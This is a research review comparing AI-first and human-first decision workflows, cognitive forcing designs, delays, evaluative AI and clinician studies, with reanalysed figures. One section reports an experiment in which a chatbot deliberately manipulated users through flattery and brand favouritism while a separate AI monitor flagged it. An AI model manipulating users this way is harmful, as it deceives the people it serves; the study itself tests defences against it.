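| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| AI-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Human-first, first prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Human-first, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The human-first group had the best final score of the six conditions in both tasks. Its lead over the AI-first group was statistically significant but tiny. A perfect prediction earned five cents, so over 40 predictions the lead was worth about two cents in bonus pay. The bottom row of the table can be calculated from the share of cases that ended badly (32% of the defendants and 26% of the loans). In the pretrial task, the human-first group did no better than someone who ignored both the profiles and the algorithm and predicted 30% for every defendant.

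Most of the human-first group's advantage over people working without the algorithm was already present in their first predictions, made before they saw any advice about the case. Green and Chen found this surprising and attribute it to people learning from the algorithm's estimates for earlier cases. In the loan task, the first predictions improved sharply after a single case. That is very fast for learning how to weigh seven facts about a loan, so people may mainly have learned what level of risk is normal.

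Answering first did not clearly make people better judges of the advice. Conditions in which participants matched the algorithm's estimate more often had better scores, so resistance to bad advice doesn't seem to explain the gain. Human-first participants relied on the algorithm no more when its estimates were good than when they were poor, and they tended to rate it as more accurate when it had done worse on the cases they saw.

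The human-first workflow did have one benefit that an average score doesn't show, which was a smaller racial disparity. AI-first participants rated Black defendants' risk higher than the algorithm did and white defendants' risk lower, with a gap of 2.3 percentage points between the two groups. In the human-first workflow, the gap was 0.6 points.

The two orders probably differed less in practice than in design, because people in an AI-first workflow could still avoid looking at the advice until they had decided. When Green and Chen asked people how they had used the algorithm, one described trying not to look at its score until reaching a conclusion.

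### Two puzzles and an AI that was always right

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found a much larger difference with two puzzles known for their tempting wrong answers. The bat-and-ball problem asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors to show that it is empty and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, though most people think it makes no difference.

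Based on Pennycook and colleagues' three-stage account, the researchers predicted that someone who had already chosen "10 cents" would notice a conflict when ChatGPT explained why the answer is 5. They analysed data from 130 UK residents, who picked from five possible answers to each puzzle. A control group of 50 had no help. Another 41 could open as many as three preset ChatGPT prompts as soon as they saw the puzzle. The remaining 39 first saw the puzzle alone and could answer or skip it, then saw it again with the prompts.

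The control group got 33% of answers right, the group with immediate access got 49%, and the group that could decide first got 67%, up from 38% on its first try. People with immediate access opened 0.63 prompts on average over the two puzzles, compared with 1.33 for those who could decide first. The difference in scores between the two ChatGPT groups was statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise because each person worked on only two puzzles, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 34 percentage points.

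The prompt counts may explain the scores. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so anyone who opened a prompt for each puzzle and followed the answer would have scored 100%. But the 41 people with immediate access opened only 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 of them never consulted ChatGPT and in effect worked alone, despite being in the "AI-first" condition. People who had already struggled with a puzzle were more willing to ask for help.

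This result suggests that people who commit to an answer don't necessarily ignore advice afterward. But the experiment couldn't test over-reliance, because ChatGPT made no mistakes. If ChatGPT had been wrong about both puzzles, the same increase in prompts might have lowered the human-first group's score. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that their design left out AI errors, over-reliance and automation bias.

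The human-first group also saw each puzzle twice, so the order of advice was not the only difference. A second look can help by itself, and being asked again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. A fourth group that answered twice without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the rise from 38% to 67% came from repetition. The first decision was also optional, but this matters less because participants skipped it only once.

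A more worrying problem is that the researchers dropped 17 people after assignment for inconsistent answers, such as reporting that they had used ChatGPT without having opened a prompt. The control group didn't have ChatGPT, so these exclusions probably fell mostly on the other two groups, which were also smaller. The workflow was meant to change how people use prompts, among other things, so dropping people on that basis can make the groups less comparable. The human-first group's first answers were only 5 points better than the control group's, which is somewhat reassuring.

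### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants in each case read about a crime and witness testimonies that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They then judged whether the probability of guilt was low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave its own assessment, which matched the testimonies in the first two cases. In the third, the AI's assessment was deliberately wrong and contradicted them.

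The AI-first group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a personal judgement once the assessment was no longer on screen. The human-first group did the same two steps in the opposite order.

In the first experiment, with 150 people from Spain, 66% of the human-first group made the right personal judgement in the case with wrong advice, compared with 37% of the AI-first group. The human-first group made those judgements before seeing the wrong advice, so the comparison shows how much damage the advice does, but not whether answering first protects people from it. Answering that question requires looking at the decisions people made with the AI's assessment in front of them.

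| Decision with the wrong advice on screen | AI-first (76 people) | Human-first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| "Medium" | 35 (46%) | 32 (43%) |
| Same as the AI | 15 (20%) | 10 (14%) |

The human-first group still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In that group, 49 people had the right answer before they saw the AI's assessment, and only 32 did afterwards. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer, but many more settled on "medium", which was also wrong. A study that counted only agreement with wrong advice would have found little over-reliance, even though the advice made decisions worse.

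The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice. With the AI's assessment on the screen, 31% of the human-first group and 30% of the AI-first group were right in all three. The share who went along with the AI at least once was 21% in the human-first group and 24% in the AI-first group, again not a significant difference. Agudo and colleagues did not find in either experiment that people who answered first agreed less with wrong advice. They had expected this effect, which Buçinca and colleagues had found in an experiment about food.

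When the advice was right, 63% of the AI-first group in the first experiment made the right personal judgement in both cases, compared with 35% of the human-first group, who hadn't yet seen the advice. The second experiment, which used more cases and a finer scale, found no significant difference. The comparison of decisions made with the AI's assessment on screen covers only the cases with wrong advice, so it can't show which workflow leads to more correct verdicts overall.

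Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and an outside auditor or committee should settle any disagreement. This is close to displacement because the first person no longer makes the final decision. Unlike in displacement, the auditor would know about the disagreement and examine it.

### Teams that talk before or after the advice

In many workplaces several people decide together, and they can look at the AI's advice before or after their discussion. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 46 master's students and 19 logic puzzles. The researchers scripted a simulated chatbot to be right on 13 puzzles and wrong on 6. All the wrong answers came after the ninth puzzle, by which time the students had some reason to trust the chatbot.

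Every student first spent a minute alone on each puzzle and recorded an answer. Then 22 of them saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer alone, while the rest worked in teams of four. AI-first teams saw the advice and had two minutes to discuss it. Group-first teams talked for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the advice and had one more minute to talk. Even the AI-first students had therefore answered each puzzle before seeing the advice, and the two kinds of team differed only in the order of advice and discussion.

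Students working alone with the AI reached 69%, about the same as the AI itself (68%). Group-first teams reached 75% and AI-first teams 79%. This is weak evidence for showing the advice early, since the gap is less than one puzzle per team. The AI-first teams also started ahead. Combining members' individual answers, weighted by confidence, gave those teams 58% and the group-first teams 50%, so the group-first teams improved more. The paper mentions six teams, but its error counts fit seven, with three AI-first and four group-first. Either way, one strong team could account for the gap.

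Natali and colleagues also measured how often people showed automation bias, where someone starts out right, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong, and conservatism bias, where someone starts out wrong, receives right advice and stays wrong. Wrong advice misled teams less than it misled students working alone, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected right advice. Teams that talked first were misled less than other teams but rejected more right advice, though the paper reports only the direction of these differences and does not test them. A human-first workflow can create the same trade-off for one person.

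A difference in measurement may explain part of it. The starting answer for group-first teams was the one they agreed on after a minute of talk, while for AI-first teams it was the weighted average of answers that members had given alone. Discussion had already corrected some of the group-first teams' easier mistakes, so the remaining ones were probably harder to correct, whatever the AI advised.

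In the group-first teams, discussion alone reduced errors from 38 to 32, and the AI advice, with another minute to consider it, reduced them to about 19. These counts conflict with the paper's description of discussion with peers as the strongest boost to performance. Natali and colleagues suspect that talking first committed teams to a shared answer, and they note that these teams had only half as long to think about the advice.

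### Starting alone takes time

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied how much time people had and whether and when they could use a chatbot built on a large language model. The 393 participants read a set of documents about a civic decision, some more trustworthy or relevant than others, and wrote an essay justifying what they would do. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use the chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

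The better order depended on the time limit. With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot wrote better essays, and those who had it from the start remembered less of the documents. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who began without the chatbot but barely helped the others. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied, so they probably would not have noticed which arrangement suited them.

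The early and late groups could use the chatbot for the same share of their time, so comparing them is a fair test of timing. But people with no chatbot also did well when they had 30 minutes. The advantage of starting alone may therefore come from reading the documents oneself and have little to do with seeing the AI's contribution second. Zhi and colleagues scored the essays but didn't measure reliance on the chatbot, so their results don't show whether people who started alone were better at spotting its mistakes.

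The paper does cite two earlier experiments that favour late access when people have enough time. Students did better on a maths test if they had attempted the practice problems before reading a language model's explanation. Writers produced more original ideas when they could use a model only in the second half of the session than when they had it throughout. The students were learning and the writers were inventing, which are different tasks from accepting or rejecting a diagnosis.

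### Low stakes and little expertise

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in these experiments to the workflow and anything else that changed with it, such as a second look at the puzzle. It is harder to know whether the same difference would appear among people who do the task for a living and have something to lose.

Stakes change how people treat advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which laypeople received wrong advice and could decline to answer. In one experiment, access to the advice cut the rate of declining from 35% to 1%. When accuracy earned money, the rate fell from 39% to 7%. Across three of the studies, paying for accuracy also made people more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. If higher stakes already make people more sceptical, experiments that pay a few cents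 per answer could exaggerate how much over-reliance a human-first workflow has to correct.

People may go along with AI more often in daily work than in experiments. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They cite a report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, whereas in their first experiment five out of six people did not follow the AI's wrong assessment. The 3.2% figure includes cases where the system was right, so it doesn't measure over-reliance.

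Researchers disagree about how much expertise matters. In their 2019 paper, Green and Chen warned against treating online workers' behaviour as a direct indication of what judges or loan officers would do. In their later work, laypeople and professionals behaved alike when using algorithms in justice decisions, and Agudo and colleagues cite this result to justify recruiting laypeople.

A professional's provisional judgement is usually worth more than a layperson's, so a human-first workflow preserves more information with professionals by keeping their judgement free of the AI's influence. But professionals may also be more confident in that judgement and less willing to give it up when the AI is right. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, find this pattern in earlier studies of radiologists, including work by Fogliato and colleagues.

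## Experiments on waiting, asking for advice and checking in steps

One way to keep people from quickly accepting AI advice is to make them answer before they see it. Designers can also delay the advice by a few seconds, show it only when someone asks, split a case into smaller checks, or present evidence without a recommendation. Several of these designs make people follow wrong advice less often, but fewer make decisions more accurate overall.

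### Three forcing designs and a plate of food

In *To Trust or to Think*, the reference point for later work, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so random guessing would get both right about 1% of the time.

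The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something that contained few. An explanation with each suggestion listed four possible replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

In one condition, people had no AI. Two standard designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. The remaining three conditions were forcing designs:

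- People chose a swap on their own, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two conditions, three of which came with a wrong suggestion in each condition. The final analysis included 199 people.

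| | No AI | Standard designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Took the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Took the AI's wrong swap | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance in the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. The reduction for the complete swap was not statistically significant. Even with forcing, people shown a wrong suggestion chose the right ingredient much less often than people without AI did on the same meals. Forcing reversed less than half of the drop in correct choices that wrong suggestions caused.

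Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so accuracy on the other three quarters can be estimated from the averages for all meals. When the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the standard designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points on these meals, while raising it by 19 points where the AI was wrong. Because right suggestions were three times as common, the losses offset most of the gain. For the complete swap, forcing raised accuracy by 6 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right, which made people slightly less accurate overall, though not significantly. These calculations are approximate because the published averages adjust for differences between participants.

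Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though their data support a milder version of this claim. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the standard ones (2.95 against 2.64). Average trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower with the forcing designs, but neither difference was statistically significant, and people didn't find the task any harder. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But this correlation might only mean that trusting people check less, whichever design they use.

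To see who benefited, the researchers used four questions to measure need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. They then split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait, and from 9% to 26% among people low in it. The share of best swaps rose from 2% to 11% in the high group but only from 3% to 6% in the low group, where the rise was not significant.

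Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs mostly help people who already like to think, and could widen the gap between them and others. But they tested each half of the sample separately, which is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the halves differed, and the gains in choosing an ingredient look similar in both. People who like to think also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the standard ones, while the other half rated both about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that stricter steps might suit people who don't enjoy thinking as much, since they may benefit from the steps and still accept them.

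### Extra seconds or a required answer

A human-first workflow gives people time to think and makes them commit to an answer. The meal experiment partly separates the two. Its 30-second wait gave people time without requiring an answer, while its decide-first design required an answer but set no minimum time.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but their results don't show whether a required answer works better than a pause or just as well. The paper's counts imply that only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

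The wait was also long for a small task. Participants took 15 minutes on average to answer 26 questions and some questionnaires, or about 35 seconds per question. Delaying a hospital AI's answer by three seconds would test something quite different.

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to use the wait to form their own idea of the answer and then check the AI's explanation against it. If they are right, a pause works because people form a provisional judgement, even though nobody records it. A cleaner test would give two groups the same time alone with each case and ask only one group to write down an answer. If both groups then resisted wrong advice equally well, committing to an answer would add nothing to the benefit of the time.

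The idea of a helpful delay came from earlier research. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found in a series of online experiments that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it was slow. The researchers suggest that a quick response is a sensible goal for a word processor, but perhaps not for an algorithm that helps decide whether someone gets parole. Knowing how accurate an algorithm is should help people decide when to follow it, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

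Besides giving people time to think, a delay can change their opinion of the AI. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) reports that people trusted algorithmic predictions less when they arrived slowly, but did not react this way to human predictions. The proposed explanation is that people consider prediction hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they take visible effort as a sign of quality only when a human makes the prediction.

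Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* raises the opposite concern, that people who associate slow answers with quality may trust a slow system too much. Both effects could occur, since people may take a pause as a sign of struggle in a forecasting tool and of careful thought in a chatbot. Either way, delaying an answer in an experiment changes people's opinion of the AI as well as their thinking time. The message in the meal experiment might also have changed people's opinion of the AI, because it presented the delay as time the AI needed.

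Waiting is a bigger problem when people are busier. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, look for AI assistance that improves both accuracy and speed, and give emergency rooms as an example of a setting where users need both. A fixed wait slows every case, including the many where the AI is right and the doctor would have agreed anyway. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, starting without the chatbot helped people who had 30 minutes but not people who had 10, which suggests that a shortage of time could also weaken the benefit of waiting.

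### Letting people ask

A button that reveals the advice has a different rationale. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people can resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts what they already think, whereas people who have asked for advice may be more willing to consider it. The researchers expected the button to be a light form of forcing, because people who asked for the advice would pay more attention to the explanation.

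The drawback is that the amount of AI help then depends on the user's habits. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people judged whether statements about food were facts or myths, and could choose whether to see ChatGPT's decisions and explanations. To raise the stakes, the researchers asked them to imagine preparing a pamphlet for an organisation concerned with children's health. How people used ChatGPT depended on their individual pattern of decision-making. If a hospital installed such a button, its staff would therefore follow different workflows.

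This also makes the design's results hard to interpret. Over-reliance may fall only because people looked at fewer suggestions. In the puzzle experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues, some people with access to ChatGPT never used it. A useful test would report how often people asked for advice and how well they judged the advice they saw.

### Checking a claim or a plan in steps

Some tasks consist of several smaller judgements. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) studied one such task, fact-checking, in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*. One claim to be checked was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The claim is true only if all three parts are true.

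Their AI system used a large language model to split each claim into such parts, find documents on each part, check the parts separately and combine the results. The experiment had 233 participants. In the multi-step workflow, participants went through the same parts with the same documents before making a final decision with the AI's advice. In the one-step workflow, participants judged the claim as a whole.

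The multi-step workflow helped when the AI's advice was misleading. People who handled the intermediate steps well could detect the problem. But across all the claims, the workflow improved neither final accuracy nor appropriate reliance. People relied on the AI less and became less confident after seeing its advice. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a more critical mindset, and warn that it can lead people to reject correct advice if they don't consider the steps carefully enough.

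Extra steps could cause this because they give people more chances to make their own mistakes, as well as more chances to catch the AI's. Suppose someone judges each part of a claim correctly 90% of the time. If a claim has three true parts, they will confirm all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the other 27% of cases, they will wrongly judge at least one part false, which gives them a reason to reject the claim even if the AI was right.

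He and colleagues tried to make people more careful by asking them to consider how useful each document was, but this made accuracy and reliance worse. Participants' reports of mental load suggest that the extra question was too much on top of a workflow that already had many steps. The researchers conclude that no single workflow suits every case.

A workflow can also add a step before users read the AI's work. Many AI tools for writing and programming now show a plan of what they will do, which users can accept as carelessly as any other output. In a study of 214 people, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions designed to make users think about such plans. In a typical task, participants had to analyse a long set of product reviews, and they clicked a button to get a plan and a draft from the AI. Some then had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review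 the draft and decide whether it was ready to use.

The researchers based two types of questions on a standard list of critical-thinking skills. One type asked people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions. A plan to summarise reviews might assume that they all describe the same version of the product. The other type asked what would happen if an important step changed. One group answered questions about assumptions, another answered what-if questions, a third answered both, and a control group went directly to the draft.

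The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental load. Asking both types was no improvement, and the researchers think combining them may even be harmful. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful. As in the meal experiment, people's opinion of a design did not reliably show how well it protected them from the AI's mistakes.

Ghosh and colleagues set out to measure over-reliance, mental load, people's opinions of the questions and how often people revised their first assessment. None of their research questions covered whether people rejected good drafts. People who search a plan for assumptions will usually find some, so the search could reduce over-reliance but also lead them to reject good drafts, a risk the multi-step fact-checkers shared.

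### Biased recommendations and manipulative chatbots

Forcing has also failed to reduce the harm from bad advice. In *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested it on decisions about violence risk in psychiatry. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), the study had 373 participants, and none of its three forcing designs reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition.

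Bias may be harder to catch than the mistakes in the meal experiment. Someone who looks at a photograph again can see the bowl of rice that the AI overlooked. But if an AI overstates the risk of violence for one group of patients, each recommendation can look reasonable on its own, and people can see the bias only by comparing many cases. Thinking more about a single patient may then produce better reasons for accepting the recommendation. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Pennycook and colleagues' account, in which extra thinking helps only if the person notices a conflict.

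Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment on a different kind of bad advice. They had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand. A separate AI system monitored the conversation for these tactics. Some participants received a briefing about manipulation in advance, others received a warning when it happened, and a control group received neither. Half of the briefing and warning groups also had to type a response, which was the forcing step.

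| Condition | Went along with the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| Control | 71.7% |
| Warning at the time, no forced response | 53.7% |
| Warning at the time, forced response | 63.0% |

Only the group that received the warning without a forced response differed from the control group by a statistically significant amount. The two warning groups didn't differ significantly from each other, and each condition had only about 30 people, so the result doesn't show that the forced response did harm, but it gives no reason to add one. Participants could also flag suspicious messages. 80% never flagged a manipulative one, but resisting the tactics didn't depend on flagging them.

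People in a long conversation must divide their attention between a forcing step and many ordinary, useful messages, unlike a doctor making one decision about one X-ray. Frequent interruptions may eventually do harm. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, refers to research in which forcing worsened automation bias, and to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

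### Evidence without a recommendation

All the designs so far either show people a recommendation eventually or let them ask for one. Tim Miller has proposed dropping the recommendation. In his framework, evaluative AI, the person considers possible answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspects a fracture would see which features of the X-ray support that and which count against it, and could ask for the same evidence about "no fracture". Miller argues that this would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the process starts from the person's own ideas.

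Le and colleagues, including Miller, tested the framework on house prices. Participants saw six facts about a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. For each fact *x* and each possible answer *h*, a statistical model calculated the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*)]

Suppose that 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 20% of the others. Good construction is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the answer "high", a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the fact doesn't matter. Adding the weights for all six facts gives the total evidence for an answer.

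The main experiment had 302 participants in three groups. The first saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence but no recommendation. The third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for all three answers but no recommendation. The model was wrong on 6 of the 12 houses.

| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence for all three answers |
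|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Prediction error (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

In the groups that didn't see the recommendation, "over-reliance" means only that people gave the same wrong answer as the model. By that measure, the evaluative group over-relied much less than the group with recommendations, and its under-reliance (rejecting right answers) was only slightly higher. Simply hiding the recommendation reduced over-reliance just as much but more than doubled under-reliance. Written explanations from another 95 participants suggest why. People who saw evidence without knowing which answer it supported found it hard to interpret and often ignored it. Those who saw evidence for every answer used it more and could see when two answers were nearly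 tied.

The evaluative design also took no extra time, which is unusual for a method of getting people to think. This suggests that the content of AI advice can matter as much as its timing.

However, the result depends heavily on the model being wrong half the time. With the evaluative design, over-reliance was 20.6 points lower than in the recommendation group, and under-reliance was 6.6 points higher. If these rates stayed the same with a better model, and everyone who avoided its wrong answer found the right one, the evaluative design would produce more correct answers only when the model was right less than about 76% of the time. The real limit would probably be lower, because there were three possible answers and some people who avoided the model's wrong answer could choose the other wrong one. People might well treat a better model differently, but the experiment doesn't show that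 they would do better without its recommendations.

The Brier score also improved only slightly. This score is the squared error that Green and Chen subtracted from 1 in their experiment. Someone who gave every answer a likelihood of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any of the three groups.

Hiding the recommendation doesn't fully hide the model's prediction. Le and colleagues point out that when all the answers are equally likely beforehand, the model predicts the one with the most total evidence, so people who add up the evidence will often reach the same answer, even when it's wrong. For one house in the high price category, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and all the participants who saw the house chose "medium".

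A more modest change is for the AI to describe a case without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose whether to call medical help or the police in mental health crises. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the biased AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

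This result contrasts sharply with the failure of forcing in the study by Vejandla and colleagues, and part of the evidence comes from clinicians. But if a flag has little influence on people when the AI is biased, it may also have little influence when the AI is right and they are wrong. The finding best supports using flags where people already decide well and the AI's fairness is in doubt.

Another approach is to show people the recommendation but only part of the explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies, one on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like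 these, a complete solution is probably easy to check, so making people reconstruct it adds effort without giving them new information.

### Friction for some cases only

Most of these experiments apply the same friction to every case, although friction can only improve a decision when something would otherwise go wrong. The FASCAI proposal would choose the amount of friction case by case. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied a version that gives people more time when the AI is likely to be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues recommend reserving the strongest forcing steps for the small share of cases where software predicts a substantial benefit. The prediction would account for the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition.

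The invented doctor read 100 X-rays, and the AI was wrong about 20 of them. She made 84 correct diagnoses in the AI-first workflow and 78 in the human-first workflow. Now suppose she has to give her own diagnosis first only on the 30 X-rays where the AI is least confident, and that these include 14 of its 20 mistakes. If her habits stay the same, she avoids about 4 errors on those 14 X-rays and makes between 2 and 3 new ones on the other 16, so her total rises from 84 to about 86.

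The gain depends on whether the AI's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. If it isn't, the 30 X-rays will contain only about 6 of the 20 mistakes, and her total falls to about 82. Even a system whose confidence is usually a good guide will sometimes be confidently wrong. Le and colleagues easily found houses for which their model was wrong with low uncertainty, and deliberately included three of them. Selective friction would not slow users down in such cases. Users might also learn that the system pauses only when it is unsure, and take the absence of a pause as a sign that they needn't check.

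Software could also adapt to the person. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes software that learns from existing records which kind of support to offer, and it treats need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between users. It cites findings that people high in the trait gain more from forcing and from explanations without recommendations. But Buçinca and colleagues suggested stricter steps for people low in the trait, and the study of violence risk found forcing least effective for those people. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether people who dislike effortful thinking should get stricter steps or some other kind of help.

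## Studies of clinicians reading images and heart tracings with AI

Most people in the online experiments had no training in the task. In the few studies that compare AI-first and human-first workflows with clinicians who read X-rays or heart tracings in their work, the AI-first workflow does as well as the human-first one or better. It is less clear how much of any advantage comes from the order itself.

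### Veterinary radiologists and X-rays of dogs

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues asked radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, the radiologists judged whether each of 33 findings was present, how likely it was, and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI system the company was considering deploying also estimated how likely each finding was, and a red triangle appeared next to those it put at 60% or higher.

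Nineteen radiologists completed the study, 11 in the AI-first group and 8 in the human-first group. The researchers had balanced the two groups for years of experience and for earlier work labelling images to train AI. The human-first group judged all the findings in an X-ray, clicked a button to reveal the AI's estimates, and could then revise their answers.

The AI-first group agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and the human-first group on 89%. The gap looks small because most findings were absent and everyone usually agreed about those. When a finding was marked with a triangle, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%. That difference is significant only by the study's fairly loose threshold of *p* < 0.1.

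The effect of the triangle is easier to see close to the cut-off. A finding the AI rates at 59% hardly differs from one it rates at 61%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists in the AI-first group reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. In the human-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%.

The human-first group's smaller jump can't be entirely due to the triangles, because these radiologists hardly used them. They changed only 70 of the 10,560 answers they had given alone, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. The study therefore in effect compares radiologists who used the AI with radiologists who mostly ignored it.

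| | AI alone | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all findings | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Share of present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Share of reported findings that were present | 52% | 42% | 39% |
| Median time per X-ray | – | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which the radiologist found the AI useful | – | 36% | 17% |

None of the differences in accuracy between the two workflows was statistically significant. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, better than either group.

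Fogliato and colleagues expected the extra step to slow people down but found no slowdown. However, the fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per X-ray and the slowest more than six, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. The human-first group still rated the AI's help with speed at only 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the AI-first group. The gap in usefulness also grew during the study, from less than 10 percentage points on the first five X-rays to about 30 on the last five.

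### Less agreement without better judgement

Lower agreement with the AI would be an improvement if the human-first radiologists had mainly rejected its mistakes. The study's correct answers came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists, so the best evidence on this comes from findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. Each finding is either present or absent, so the published accuracy figures also show how often people followed the AI.

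| Findings with little expected disagreement | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 96% | 94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| Difference | 58 points | 60 points |

The human-first group followed both right and wrong advice less often. The two groups were practically equal at telling right advice from wrong (bottom row), given standard errors of up to 4 points. People would produce much the same pattern if they gave all advice a little less weight, without any idea which of it was wrong.

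On these findings, the AI-first group was 2 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, AI-first gives more correct answers if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on 94% of all findings.

The groups also differed in when they asked for a second opinion from a colleague. When AI-first radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not marked, they asked for one 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the human-first group. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the AI-first group asked less often than the human-first group, in 1% of cases compared with 3%.

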